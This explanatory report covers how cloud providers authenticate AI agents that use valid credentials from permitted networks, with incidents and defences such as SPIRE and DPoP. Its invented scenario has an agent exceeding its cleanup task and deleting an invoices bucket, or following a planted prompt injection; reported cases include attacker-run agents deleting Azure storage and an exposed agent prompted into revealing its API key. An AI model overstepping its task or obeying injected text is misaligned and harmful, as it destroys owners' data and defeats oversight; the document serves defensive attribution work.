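# Detecting AI agents that use valid credentials from permitted networks, and attributing their actions across cloud providers

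## How a cloud service decides who is calling

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google rent out storage, databases and computing power over a network. Programs reach these services through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other software. A request for anything not public carries a credential, which is secret or signed data that the provider uses to identify the calling account. The principal is the account or identity that the provider then records as having made the request. It can be a person or a non-human identity, which is an account that an organisation sets up for software to use.

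AI agents are a recent addition to that software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, defines an agent by its ability to act on decisions that a model makes while it is running, whereas conventional software follows rules written beforehand. But if an agent's credential is valid and its requests come from an expected network, the provider has no obvious reason to treat it differently from any other client application, such as a payroll system. Detection means noticing that an agent is doing something it should not. Attribution means establishing which credential, workload, agent run and responsible party are behind an action. A workload is a running program, container or virtual machine, and an agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, with its own instructions and context. Both detection and attribution start from what the provider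 checks and records.

### One request, from credential to decision

In an invented example, a company has an agent that deletes unused test storage every night. The agent runs in a container on AWS and uses a role, an identity that people or programs take on for a limited session and that carries a set of permissions. The company named this role StorageCleanup and gave it permission to delete buckets, which hold files in Amazon's S3 service. At 02:17 one night, the agent sends a request to delete a bucket named invoices-archive.

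The container has already obtained a temporary credential from AWS's token service by assuming the role, and it signs the request with that credential. *How IAM works*, AWS's guide to its Identity and Access Management system, lists what a request includes: the action, the resource, the principal, data about the resource such as its tags, and data about the environment (the IP address, the client software, the time and whether the connection is encrypted). AWS gathers this information into a "request context" and bases its decision on it.

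IAM first authenticates the caller by matching the credential to a principal that the account trusts. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* lists an exception for only a few services, including S3, that accept some anonymous requests. For example, according to Microsoft, an API that receives a signed token verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the issuer is the expected one, and accepts the token only if it names that API as its audience, the service for which Microsoft issued it. These checks cover only properties of the token, so the result is the same whether a script, an agent or a person at a terminal presents it.

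Authorisation determines whether this principal may take this action on this resource. AWS refuses a request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides every permission. If the organisation has also set outer limits, for instance on a whole account or a single session, each of those must allow the request too. In the example, the StorageCleanup role allows bucket deletion and no policy protects invoices-archive, so the request succeeds. AWS would have refused it if the company had limited the role to buckets with a "test" tag. The agent's instructions don't affect the decision, because the request context has no field for them.

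The provider may also check the address or network that a request appears to come from. AWS does this during authorisation. Its *Processing the request context* includes the IP address among the facts compared with policy, so a company can write a rule that admits only its own address range. Microsoft offers a similar check earlier, when an application asks for a token. *Conditional Access for workload identities* describes a policy that blocks a service principal (the identity of an application within a customer's directory) if it asks from outside a permitted range. The policy does not check later requests made with the token. It also does not cover managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages, or third-party applications.

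### The audit record

AWS records the request in CloudTrail, its audit log. The simplified record below describes the invented deletion. Its field names are from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, and the fields that describe the caller are from AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| eventTime | 14 September 2026, 02:17:08 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
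| eventSource | Amazon S3 | The service that received it |
| eventName | DeleteBucket | The action |
| requestParameters | bucket: invoices-archive | Details that the caller sent |
| sourceIPAddress | 203.0.113.64 | The network origin |
| userAgent | AWS SDK for Java | The client software |
| userIdentity: type | AssumedRole | The caller used temporary role credentials |
| userIdentity: arn | StorageCleanup / nightly | The role and the name of the session |
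| userIdentity: accessKeyId | ASIAEXAMPLE | The identifier of the temporary credential |
| sessionContext: creationDate | 14 September 2026, 02:00:05 UTC | When AWS issued the credential |
| sessionContext: mfaAuthenticated | false | No multifactor sign-in |
| requestID | EXAMPLE123 | The service's own identifier for the request |

A refused request would leave a similar record with an error code and message added, so the log can show what a principal attempted as well as what it did. Other providers record comparable facts under other names. The userAgent field describes a software library, so it may not distinguish an agent from an ordinary script that uses the same library.

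### Types of credential and how long they last

The lifetime of a credential determines how long a copy of it remains useful, and lifetimes run from minutes to indefinitely. An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests, and it commonly works until somebody deletes it. It may not even identify a principal. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains that a standard key ties a request to a project for billing and quota, which leaves Google's access management with no caller whose permissions it could check. (Google also has keys that stand for a service account, its name for a non-human identity.)

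Other long-lived credentials do identify a principal. An AWS access key consists of an identifier and a secret that a program uses to sign its requests. These keys do not expire, and AWS recommends temporary credentials instead. A Google service account has no password but can have a private key, and Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* compares having access to that key with knowing a user's password. These keys do not expire by default either, which Google Cloud attributes to the need to keep operations running, but an organisation can limit the lifetime of new keys.

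In Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity system, an application can identify itself with a client secret, which is effectively a password for the application. Microsoft caps a secret's lifetime at 24 months, recommends less than 12, and advises against using client secrets in production. According to Practical 365's *Management Policies for Apps and Service Principals at Tenant and App Level*, the cap applies to secrets that administrators create in the Entra admin centre, while secrets created programmatically can last much longer.

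An application typically exchanges a client secret or private key for an access token, which it sends with its requests. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, though Google Cloud's *Token types* mentions some that a customer can tie to an additional credential. Tokens that require proof of possession of a private key are called sender-constrained tokens. Access tokens are short-lived. Microsoft gives each one a random default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, 75 on average, to spread out the demand for new ones. Google Cloud says its service account tokens last one hour by default.

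AWS's counterpart is the temporary role credentials used in the example. They last an hour by default and at least 15 minutes. An administrator can set each role's maximum to between one and twelve hours. When the credentials expire, the program can request new ones if it still has permission, so an agent can work all night on one-hour credentials.

### Why a program cannot answer a multifactor prompt

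Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, typically a code from a phone or a tap on a notification. This depends on a person being present with the device, and nobody is there when the cleanup agent runs at 02:17. The company could store the secret that generates the codes next to the agent's other credential, but anyone who copied one could then copy the other, so the second factor would add little protection.

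The first difference Microsoft lists between workload identities and user accounts is that workload identities cannot perform multifactor authentication. Microsoft says elsewhere that enforcing it would "severely disrupt application functionality". A person can, however, supply a multifactor code when requesting temporary role credentials, which a program can then use unattended. This check covers only the issuing of the credentials, not each later request, and AWS does not support it when software exchanges an outside provider's identity token for a role. The value "false" in the sample record is therefore normal for a non-human identity and does not indicate an intruder.

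### Three cases behind the same record

The request to delete invoices-archive could have come about in at least three ways.

An outsider may have stolen the StorageCleanup credential and given it to their own agent, which sent the request from a permitted network. In that case, someone to whom the company never granted the role is using it, and the company's own agent may have been idle at the time.

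Or the company's agent may have exceeded its task while using credentials that the company gave it. It was asked to remove unused test storage, found an old bucket that nobody had opened for months, and treated it as unused. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute the difficulty to how people delegate to agents. A user states a goal and the agent selects the operations, often after looking at intermediate results, so nobody can list the necessary permissions exactly in advance. Different ways of reaching the same goal use different resources, and permission for one may not cover another. Zhou and Zhang also warn that completing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. Here, a report of "storage cleared" would be accurate but would not show whether the agent was authorized to remove that bucket.

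In the remaining case, hostile input redirected the agent. Suppose somebody else had planted text in one of the files it inspected, telling it to delete the invoices. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an agent may follow such text as though its operator had written it. This is called prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang note that a retrieved document may inform an agent's decision but does not acquire authority merely by entering the agent's context. The cloud service cannot apply that distinction because it receives only the resulting request.

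*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that injected prompts, stolen credentials and abused tool access all leave the underlying model unchanged. Confirming that the right model is in use therefore would not distinguish the three cases. The company needs to distinguish them because the remedies differ. Revoking the credential stops a thief who cannot get another, but an agent that misjudged its task would repeat the mistake with a new credential. If an injected prompt redirected the agent, the company has to find that prompt.

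### Four levels of attribution

The first level is the credential. In the sample record, the caller used temporary credential ASIAEXAMPLE, which AWS issued for a session of the StorageCleanup role. AWS cautions that the access key identifier can be missing or empty for security reasons, in which case the role and session name remain. If several agents share a key, the credential does not identify which of them made the call. Otsuka and colleagues cite second-hand figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treat agents as independent principals.

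The next step is to identify the workload that made the call. The IP address in the record may not be enough, because several containers can share one address, and an intruder's program inside the same network may share it too. For some services, including AWS's container service, CloudTrail can add a field for the resource to which AWS issued the credential. This field is useful evidence of where the credential originated, but it does not prove where somebody used it. Even a verified workload would not establish which agent was running in it. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", and one agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once.

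The agent run is even harder to identify, because none of the fields holds the model, the instructions or the task. Credentials and runs also do not correspond one to one. A credential that lasts an hour can serve several short runs, while a three-hour run may renew its credential and appear under three or more identifiers. The session name could help if the software that assumes the role puts a run identifier there, but the caller supplies that name, so it does not prove which run made the call. In the example, the name is "nightly", which could refer to any of the agent's runs.

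The last step is to identify the responsible party, who could be the engineer who set the task, the company, the thief, or whoever planted the text. Two optional CloudTrail fields can help. The sourceIdentity field holds the original user behind a role session, once an administrator has configured AWS to collect it. The onBehalfOf field holds the user for whom a call was made, but only when the call comes through AWS's central sign-in service for staff. The sample record has neither. With sourceIdentity, an investigator could have identified the user behind the session, which would help if the company's agent had misjudged its task. But if a thief had copied the session's credential, the field would still contain the legitimate user's name, and whoever planted an instruction would not appear in the record at all.

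## Why valid credentials and permitted network origins pass perimeter controls

AWS would have admitted the StorageCleanup request whether it came from a thief's agent, a mistaken agent or a hijacked agent. A perimeter control admits requests at a system's boundary based on their credentials and network origin. This check and the permission check can be written together as a short logical formula that shows which facts can affect the outcome.

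### The access decision as a formula

Let c be the credential on a request, p the principal to which it belongs, a the action, x the resource and o the network origin. The service admits the request when three conditions hold together:

Admit = Valid(c) ∧ Permitted(p, a, x) ∧ Allowed(o)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false condition is enough for a refusal.

Checking that a credential is valid, Valid(c), involves several smaller checks. Zuplo's developer guide *Authenticate an MCP server with Microsoft Entra ID (Azure AD) managed identity* lists them for a server that offers tools to AI agents. The server verifies the token's signature, checks the audience, issuer and customer directory, and only then reads the calling workload's identifier. It verifies the signature with stored copies of Microsoft's public keys and never contacts Entra. So if an administrator disables the application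 a minute after Entra issues the token, a server that makes only these checks will still accept the token until it expires.

Permitted(p, a, x) stands for all the policies that apply to the principal, including any outer limits on the account or session. Allowed(o) is the address rule. If an organisation has not written one, Allowed(o) is true for every address on the internet.

The formula does not include who holds the credential or why they made the request. The service therefore treats anyone who has the credential as its rightful holder, and it gives the same answer to two requests with the same c, a, x and o, even if the company's agent sent one and a thief sent the other.

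The permission term limits purpose to some extent, as restricting StorageCleanup to "test" buckets would have done. Within those limits, though, the reason for an action makes no difference, because deleting a test bucket to save money and deleting it to destroy evidence are the same action on the same resource.

### How an origin comes to be permitted

The simplest way for an agent to pass an address rule is for the company to deploy it in a container that the rule is meant to admit. If the agent then misjudges its task, or follows an instruction that somebody planted in a file, its requests still come from the expected program at a permitted address. No address rule can catch these requests, however narrow the company makes it, so only the permission term can restrict them.

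An outsider's agent can get the same position by running on a compromised workload inside the network. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises a case from the second quarter of 2026 that Google's threat intelligence group described. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an attacker, probably motivated by money, who had compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up several cooperating AI agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed technical problems as they arose. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* adds that they did so without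 any manual intervention.

The traffic came from the victim's own legitimate addresses, so third parties that blocked only known hostile addresses would probably have missed it. The published descriptions do not show that those addresses were on any third party's allowed list. If the victim's own services accepted requests from the company's cloud servers, an agent on one of those servers would have met the address condition, but it would still have needed a valid credential and the right permissions. Google says that it has not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, so the six hours involved automation that a person set up and aimed.

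The remaining way is through a service or connection that the organisation has approved and many people share. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) reports an example involving GitHub, where developers store and build software. In August 2025 attackers tampered with a popular software package called nx, and a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 used a developer's GitHub token stolen in that attack to enter the victim's GitHub environment. The victim had set up federation, in which one provider accepts identity tokens issued by another, so that its GitHub pipelines could work in AWS. The group obtained temporary AWS credentials through a GitHub service account, then used an overly permissive role to create an administrator role. It went from a stolen token to full control of the AWS account in less than 72 hours. AWS had issued genuine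 credentials over a route that the customer had approved. AI played a smaller part than in Google's case, with the malicious package using an AI tool already on the developer's machine to search for secrets.

A virtual private network (VPN) has a similar effect, because everyone connected through it may appear to come from the same few addresses. Attackers value this access. Microsoft (2026) described how a group it tracks as Storm-2949 took data from a victim's Microsoft 365 applications and Azure production systems. According to @IT's Japanese coverage, *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026), the group searched the victim's files particularly for VPN settings and remote access instructions. Neither account mentions an AI agent.

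### ConnectWise: one credential, many customers

ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' IT. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, backs up customers' email, files and Teams data from Microsoft 365. Cloud Backup is a multi-tenant application, which means many customers have each given the same application access to their own tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds a single customer's accounts and data. In October 2026 attackers used stolen ConnectWise application credentials to sign in to customers' tenants. The security company Huntress said the credential "works against every tenant the app is consented in", in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*. How the attackers stole it is unknown.

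On 21 October Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator states an objective, one AI agent divides it into goals, a planner assigns short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. ARTEX can use any AI model. Cybersecurity360 dates its release to July 2026 and reports Microsoft's judgement that it introduces no new attack techniques. It mainly makes attacks faster. In several of Storm-0940's intrusions, the group had privileged access within three hours of first targeting the organisation.

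News reports have conflated several counts. The table separates the figures in Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*.

| Event | Number | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants where the group attempted to sign in with ConnectWise application credentials | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
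| Tenants with sign-in activity from the attacker's address, as of 17 October | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
| Tenants in the Huntress count with successful sign-ins | More than 300 | Huntress |
| Failed password guesses, 10–14 October, against 327 accounts at eight organisations | More than 151,000 | Microsoft |
| Successful password guesses in the same period | None | Microsoft |

Microsoft and Huntress counted separately, so dividing 300 by 2,250 would not give a success rate. Microsoft also warns that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean anyone accessed or took customer data.

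The password guessing was a separate, failed attempt that peaked at 2,900 failures a minute on 11 October. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes a sentence from Microsoft's post that links that rate to the 2,250 tenants, which makes the password guessing and the application sign-ins look like one operation. The reported rate for the application credentials is much lower, at more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes using four credentials, or more than 50 a minute.

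Account lockouts blocked almost 98% of the password guesses. They don't stop an attacker who has the application's real credential, because the credential check, Valid(c), succeeds on the first attempt in any tenant that has admitted the application.

The application was also permitted to do a great deal, because a backup product needs wide access. According to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*, it had permission to read and change the customer's directory. In one tenant, Huntress saw a ConnectWise application give itself the highest administrator role, then add new secrets, valid until 2028, to two other applications, one of them Huntress's own. ConnectWise disabled seven application identities on 17 October, but that could not invalidate credentials the attackers had already added to other companies' applications.

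The origin term sets this case apart from the usual description of an attacker on a permitted network. Huntress first noticed the application signing in from a commercial hosting address. The attackers did not need to pass through ConnectWise's network or a customer's. Microsoft's Conditional Access for workload identities, which checks where an application requests its token from, does not cover third-party applications, so customers could not have used it to restrict this one to ConnectWise's addresses, and Allowed(o) was in effect true for every origin.

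A smaller wave of attempts against 16 tenants, in fields such as national security and critical minerals, failed. Most of those organisations did not use ConnectWise, so the application was not in their tenants and the stolen credential did not work there.

Microsoft says AI agents signed in on the group's behalf, but Huntress saw the sign-ins move through tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and took this as a sign that a script was working through a list. Both could be right, since an agent can run a script. A tenant would have admitted either.

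The method is not new. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists earlier groups that misused service principals, including APT29 and HAFNIUM. Microsoft (2025) reported that the group Silk Typhoon had compromised multi-tenant applications, potentially allowing it to move between customers. AI agents let an attacker exploit this kind of existing trust faster and in more places at once.

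### Two service principals in Azure

Storm-3168, also known as JADEPUFFER, did its damage inside one organisation, whereas the credentials in the ConnectWise case gave access to many. Security researchers had already linked the group to a ransomware operation in the summer of 2026 that an AI agent ran almost entirely. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes how the group later used two service principals in a victim's Azure environment.

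The first was used for exploration and made more than 300 successful discovery requests over about 15.5 hours. The second also explored, then attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. The most destructive part lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. The group also deleted a key vault, which holds secrets for other programs, and retrieved access keys to storage accounts.

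All of this relied on roles that the victim had assigned to the second service principal. "Storage Account Contributor" permitted it to manage storage accounts, so deleting one was an authorised action. Resource locks, which prevent deletion even by an otherwise authorised principal, still stopped some deletions, as did deletion protection on the storage itself. In the formula, these safeguards made Permitted(p, a, x) false for certain resources while the role remained in place. Attempts to delete SQL databases failed because the requests used a version of the API that Azure did not support, so a corrected request might have succeeded.

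Microsoft calls the attacks "agentic-driven" in the title of its report. It cites the timing, the overlapping use of five access tokens and the division of work between them, with four used for deletion and one for listing storage and retrieving keys. This is good evidence of automation, but a conventional program could also run tasks in parallel. The case for an AI agent is stronger because, in the group's earlier operation, the security company Sysdig found natural-language reasoning in the attack code and retries that adapted to errors.

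The origin of the credentials is also uncertain. Microsoft found that an employee had posted one service principal's secret in a public GitHub issue. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that somebody later edited the post, but the secret stayed readable in its edit history. Microsoft could not establish whether the group had used that secret.

### A leaked secret and five minutes

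In another case, the agent certainly got in with a leaked secret. Microsoft reported in early November 2026 that an AI agent had searched public GitHub repositories, found an application's client secret and signed in to Entra as the corresponding service principal. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets. According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), the report dates from 5 November, and the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average.

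Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by the security company GitGuardian, adds that the agent's first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong API version. The agent succeeded with the correct version only about 28 seconds later. Storm-3168's database deletions had failed with the same kind of error.

Reports disagree on whether the agent was part of ARTEX. GitGuardian places the case in a campaign built on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360 says that Microsoft credits agentic software in general and does not name ARTEX for this case, but it then goes further and states that the agent was a different one. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* seems to paraphrase Microsoft more closely. It says that attackers used agentic tools to search GitHub for secrets, and that "agentic tooling like ARTEX" lets them do this faster and at greater scale.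 Because this wording names ARTEX only as an example of a type of tool, it does not establish whether ARTEX was used in the five-minute case, and the agent is best treated as unidentified.

ARTEX can evidently manage the first step, finding credentials. GitGuardian gave a version with no dedicated secret scanner a simulated repository containing nine credentials. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, and it started looking within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt did not mention credentials. The model then declined to use what it had found, so the test did not show how an agent would fare afterwards. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the setup is simple and the result is unsurprising.

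GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new such secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Over 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026. Deleting a secret from a file does not help much, because the repository's history keeps the old version. Valid(c) becomes false only when somebody revokes the credential or it expires.

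### What origin restrictions stop

An address rule would have helped in the five-minute case, unless the agent was already on a permitted network. If the application had belonged to the victim's own directory and a Conditional Access policy had limited it to the company's addresses, an agent signing in from elsewhere would have received no token, even with the correct secret. The company could also have restricted access to the vault itself. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns hackers are exploiting password resets* reports that Microsoft advised customers to limit public access to their key vaults after the Storm-2949 intrusion.

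The main value of Allowed(o) is that someone who steals a credential also needs a position inside the permitted network, which takes more work and creates more opportunities for somebody to notice. According to Biometric Update's article on Google's findings, an attacker found an exposed dashboard for an agent run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The attacker prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider and used the key for about three weeks. METR put the value of the model credits at about $600,000. The key would have been far less useful elsewhere if it had worked only from METR's own addresses, but the attacker could still have used the exposed dashboard to instruct an agent inside the network.

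Entra's policy checks the address only when someone requests a token, so a person who later copies a bearer token can use it from another address until it expires, unless the service that receives it has its own address rule. Storm-3168's main burst of deletions took about seven minutes, well within a token's usual lifetime. An address condition in an AWS policy applies to each request, so a copied credential fails outside the permitted network.

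Entra's check also leaves out managed identities, but these give developers no secret to leave in a repository. Microsoft recommends them for that reason, and they would have prevented a leak like the one behind the five-minute case. However, any program with enough control of the machine may be able to request a token in the identity's name. Storm-2949 tried to do this from virtual machines it had taken over. Managed identities therefore reduce the danger from leaked secrets but not from compromised workloads, whose requests come from a permitted address.

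Another AWS intrusion, investigated by the security company Sygnia, involved both dangers. The attacker used AI to do in 72 hours what would otherwise have taken weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that the attacker first obtained an access key through a weakness in an internet-facing application. Sygnia recommended accepting cloud management requests only from trusted locations, which would block such a key when it is used from outside them. But the attacker had also gained remote control of virtual machines and containers inside the victim's environment, and an address rule that trusts those machines would accept their requests. Sygnia also recommended separating the internal networks from one another and allowing workloads to connect only to approved outside destinations, which addresses this second problem.

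An address rule is also only as secure as the permission to change it. Storm-2949 controlled an identity with extensive rights in Azure. @IT reports that the group changed a database server's firewall rules to admit outside connections, signed in with credentials it had already collected, and took the data. In the formula, Allowed(o) was no longer independent of Permitted(p, a, x), because the identity's permissions included changing the rule. A company can keep the two conditions independent by giving no workload the right both to read a database and to edit its network rules. It also needs a record of every change to those rules, because Storm-2949 deleted its own rules afterwards and the current settings would have shown nothing wrong.

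## Binding a credential to a running agent

The formula for the access decision doesn't connect the credential to the program that presents it. An identity binding adds that connection by verifiably linking a credential to the workload, agent run or person entitled to use it. An issuer can check which program is asking before it issues a credential, and a service can check on every request that the caller holds a private key that only the rightful user should have.

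### How SPIRE identifies a workload

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for naming workloads and giving them identity documents. SPIRE is software that implements it. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and a related standards effort as the most mature option for authenticating agents. SPIRE relies on attestation, which is evidence from the platform about which workload is running and where. It consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it has nothing to do with AI.)

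Suppose the company with the storage cleanup agent adopts SPIRE. An administrator first writes a registration entry, which names the workload (for example, spiffe://example.org/storage-cleanup) and lists the conditions it must meet. This workload must run on a machine tagged "maintenance" and use a particular service account in Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the next steps on AWS.

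The helper first proves which machine it is on, a step called node attestation. It gets an instance identity document describing the virtual machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server confirms with AWS that the document is genuine and can look up further facts, such as the machine's tags. It then gives the helper an identity document and only the registration entries for its machine, so a helper on one of the company's web servers would never receive the cleanup agent's identity. Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes can supply equivalent evidence. If a machine has no such evidence, an administrator can give it a join token that works once.

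Workload attestation comes next, when the cleanup agent's container requests an identity from the helper. The helper uses the operating system to identify the calling process, then collects facts about it, such as its user account, file path or Kubernetes service account. If these match the registration entry, the helper returns the identity document, which it has normally fetched from the server in advance. Because the container presents no password, the company has no secret to store for it, as with a managed identity.

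SPIFFE calls the identity document an SVID. Its three forms differ in how well they protect against theft. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* compares them, and the default lifetimes below are from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*.

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Certificate | Signed token | Signed token that contains the workload's public key |
| Use requires a private key | Yes | No | Yes |
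| What it authenticates | A connection | A request | A request |
| Lifetime | 1 hour by default | 5 minutes by default | Typically minutes to hours |

The JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so a service that receives one can use it to impersonate the original workload to another service, although the token's stated audience limits where this works. The WIT-SVID fixes this weakness, but SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* still lists it as experimental, and SPIRE disables it by default.

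The helper renews certificates automatically. By default, it replaces each one halfway through its lifetime, which is after about 30 minutes for a one-hour certificate.

However, S3 does not accept a SPIFFE document, so the cleanup agent must exchange it for AWS credentials through federation. SPIRE includes a plugin that publishes its public keys to the AWS service that performs the exchange. AWS then issues ordinary temporary credentials. The attested identity protects only the exchange, not later requests to S3, so anyone who copies the credentials can use them elsewhere until they expire, unless a rule restricts which network addresses can use them.

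### Tokens that need a private key

Protecting the later requests requires a sender-constrained token. Two standards define such tokens for OAuth, a common framework in which an authorisation server issues access tokens to programs.

One way to bind a credential to a running agent builds on TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* describes how an authorisation server can tie a token to the client's certificate. The API then accepts the token only over a connection that the client opened with the same certificate. A SPIRE certificate works for this, but an agent that receives a new certificate every 30 minutes also needs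 a new token each time, because the old one no longer matches.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies a method that needs no client certificate. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it attaches a proof, a short message signed with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. Every later request needs a new proof containing the request's method (such as DELETE) and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The API verifies the signature, confirms that the token belongs to the key that signed the proof, and checks that the method and address match the request.

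Both standards add a condition to the access decision:

Admit = Valid(c) ∧ Proof(k, r) ∧ Permitted(p, a, x) ∧ Allowed(o)

Proof(k, r) is true when the sender of request r has proved that it holds k, the private key tied to credential c. What a thief can do with c now depends on what else they stole, as the table shows for DPoP.

| What the thief has | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| The token alone | Nothing at a service that checks proofs |
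| The token and one captured proof | Send another request to the same address with the same method, usually for seconds or minutes |
| The token and proofs made in advance | Send the requests those proofs cover, from any machine, until the token expires |
| Control of code inside the client, but no copy of the key | Make any request the client could, while the client is online |
| The token and the private key | Make new requests from any machine until the token expires |

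A service can block the reuse of captured proofs by recording their identifiers and rejecting repeats, though this is difficult when several servers share an address but keep separate records. Insiders can also misuse proofs by making them in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine for later use, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied.

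DPoP does not sign the body of a request, so it relies on TLS to prevent tampering in transit. It also offers no protection if a service ignores the proof and treats the token as a bearer token. To guard against this, SPIFFE forbids workloads from sending a WIT-SVID in the part of a request where services normally look for bearer tokens.

### What the key does in the three cases

An agent that found a DPoP token in a log file could not use it without the matching private key. But a thief with a client secret, like the one in the five-minute case, could create a new key pair and use the secret to request a token tied to it. DPoP does not authenticate the client, so the company would also have to replace the secret with something a thief cannot copy, such as an attested identity or a private key kept in hardware.

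A thief who controls a workload can use its key. If a security module holds the key and does not release it, the thief cannot copy it, but Fett and colleagues note that the thief can still have the module make proofs and send them from another machine. Similarly, in SPIRE, an attacker who controls a machine's operating system also controls the facts that the helper checks, and so can probably obtain the identity of every workload registered to that machine. The server limits the damage to those workloads by sending each helper only its own entries.

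When the company's own agent misjudges its task or follows planted text, every check still correctly passes because the right container is running on the right machine with the right key. SPIRE can require a particular container image (the packaged program and its files), which would expose a substituted program. But the image doesn't include the agent's task or input files, which the agent reads after it starts. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects, describes the verification as covering the infrastructure and how the workload was provisioned onto it, neither of which changes when an agent reads a malicious file.

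The binding still helps an investigator in these cases. If the key could not leave the container and the service required fresh proofs, the deletion of invoices-archive must have involved that container. The investigator can then look there for a bad decision, a planted instruction or an intruder, and does not have to search elsewhere for a copied token.

### Twenty agent runs in one container

Suppose the container now handles twenty agent runs at once, each clearing storage for a different team. At 02:17, run 13 reads a file containing a planted instruction and deletes invoices-archive.

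If all twenty runs are inside one process, the SPIRE helper treats them as one caller and gives them one identity. Moving each run into its own process would not be enough, because twenty processes with the same user account and service account would match the same registration entry. SPIFFE permits an issuer to give the same WIT-SVID, with the same key, to several instances of a workload on one machine, but advises implementers to consider the effect on auditing and revocation. In this example, every request would appear in the log under storage-cleanup, and revoking the shared identity to stop run 13 would also stop the other nineteen.

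The investigator now has twenty candidate runs, or six if fourteen had finished by 02:17. The software that manages the runs may also have logged which run called the deletion tool, but that log comes from inside the container, so an intruder there could have altered it.

The company could instead give each run its own container, with a label and a registration entry for that run. SPIRE can use Docker container labels as evidence. It can also use information about jobs in Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, where one job could correspond to one agent run. The scheduler has to set the label, because an agent that chose its own could claim to be another run. Separate identities also make the optional identifier in a WIT-SVID more useful. If the issuer and the receiving service both log it, an investigator can trace the token from the request back to when it was issued.

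This approach requires the company to start more containers and create and remove more entries, but it keeps each run's memory and credentials separate from those of other runs. The company would need that separation anyway if some runs handle untrusted files.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft has deployed Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts. It has three main kinds of object. A blueprint defines a type of agent and holds the credentials that the agent's software uses to sign in. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in a customer's directory and can create agent identities there. An agent identity is an individual agent's account, and administrators can assign permissions to it.

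Because an agent identity has no credential of its own, the software signs in with the blueprint's credential and specifies which agent identity to act as. Entra then issues a token for that identity. Creating one agent identity for each of the twenty teams, instead of one service principal for all of them, would let the company see in its logs which team's agent made a request and limit each agent to its own team's storage.

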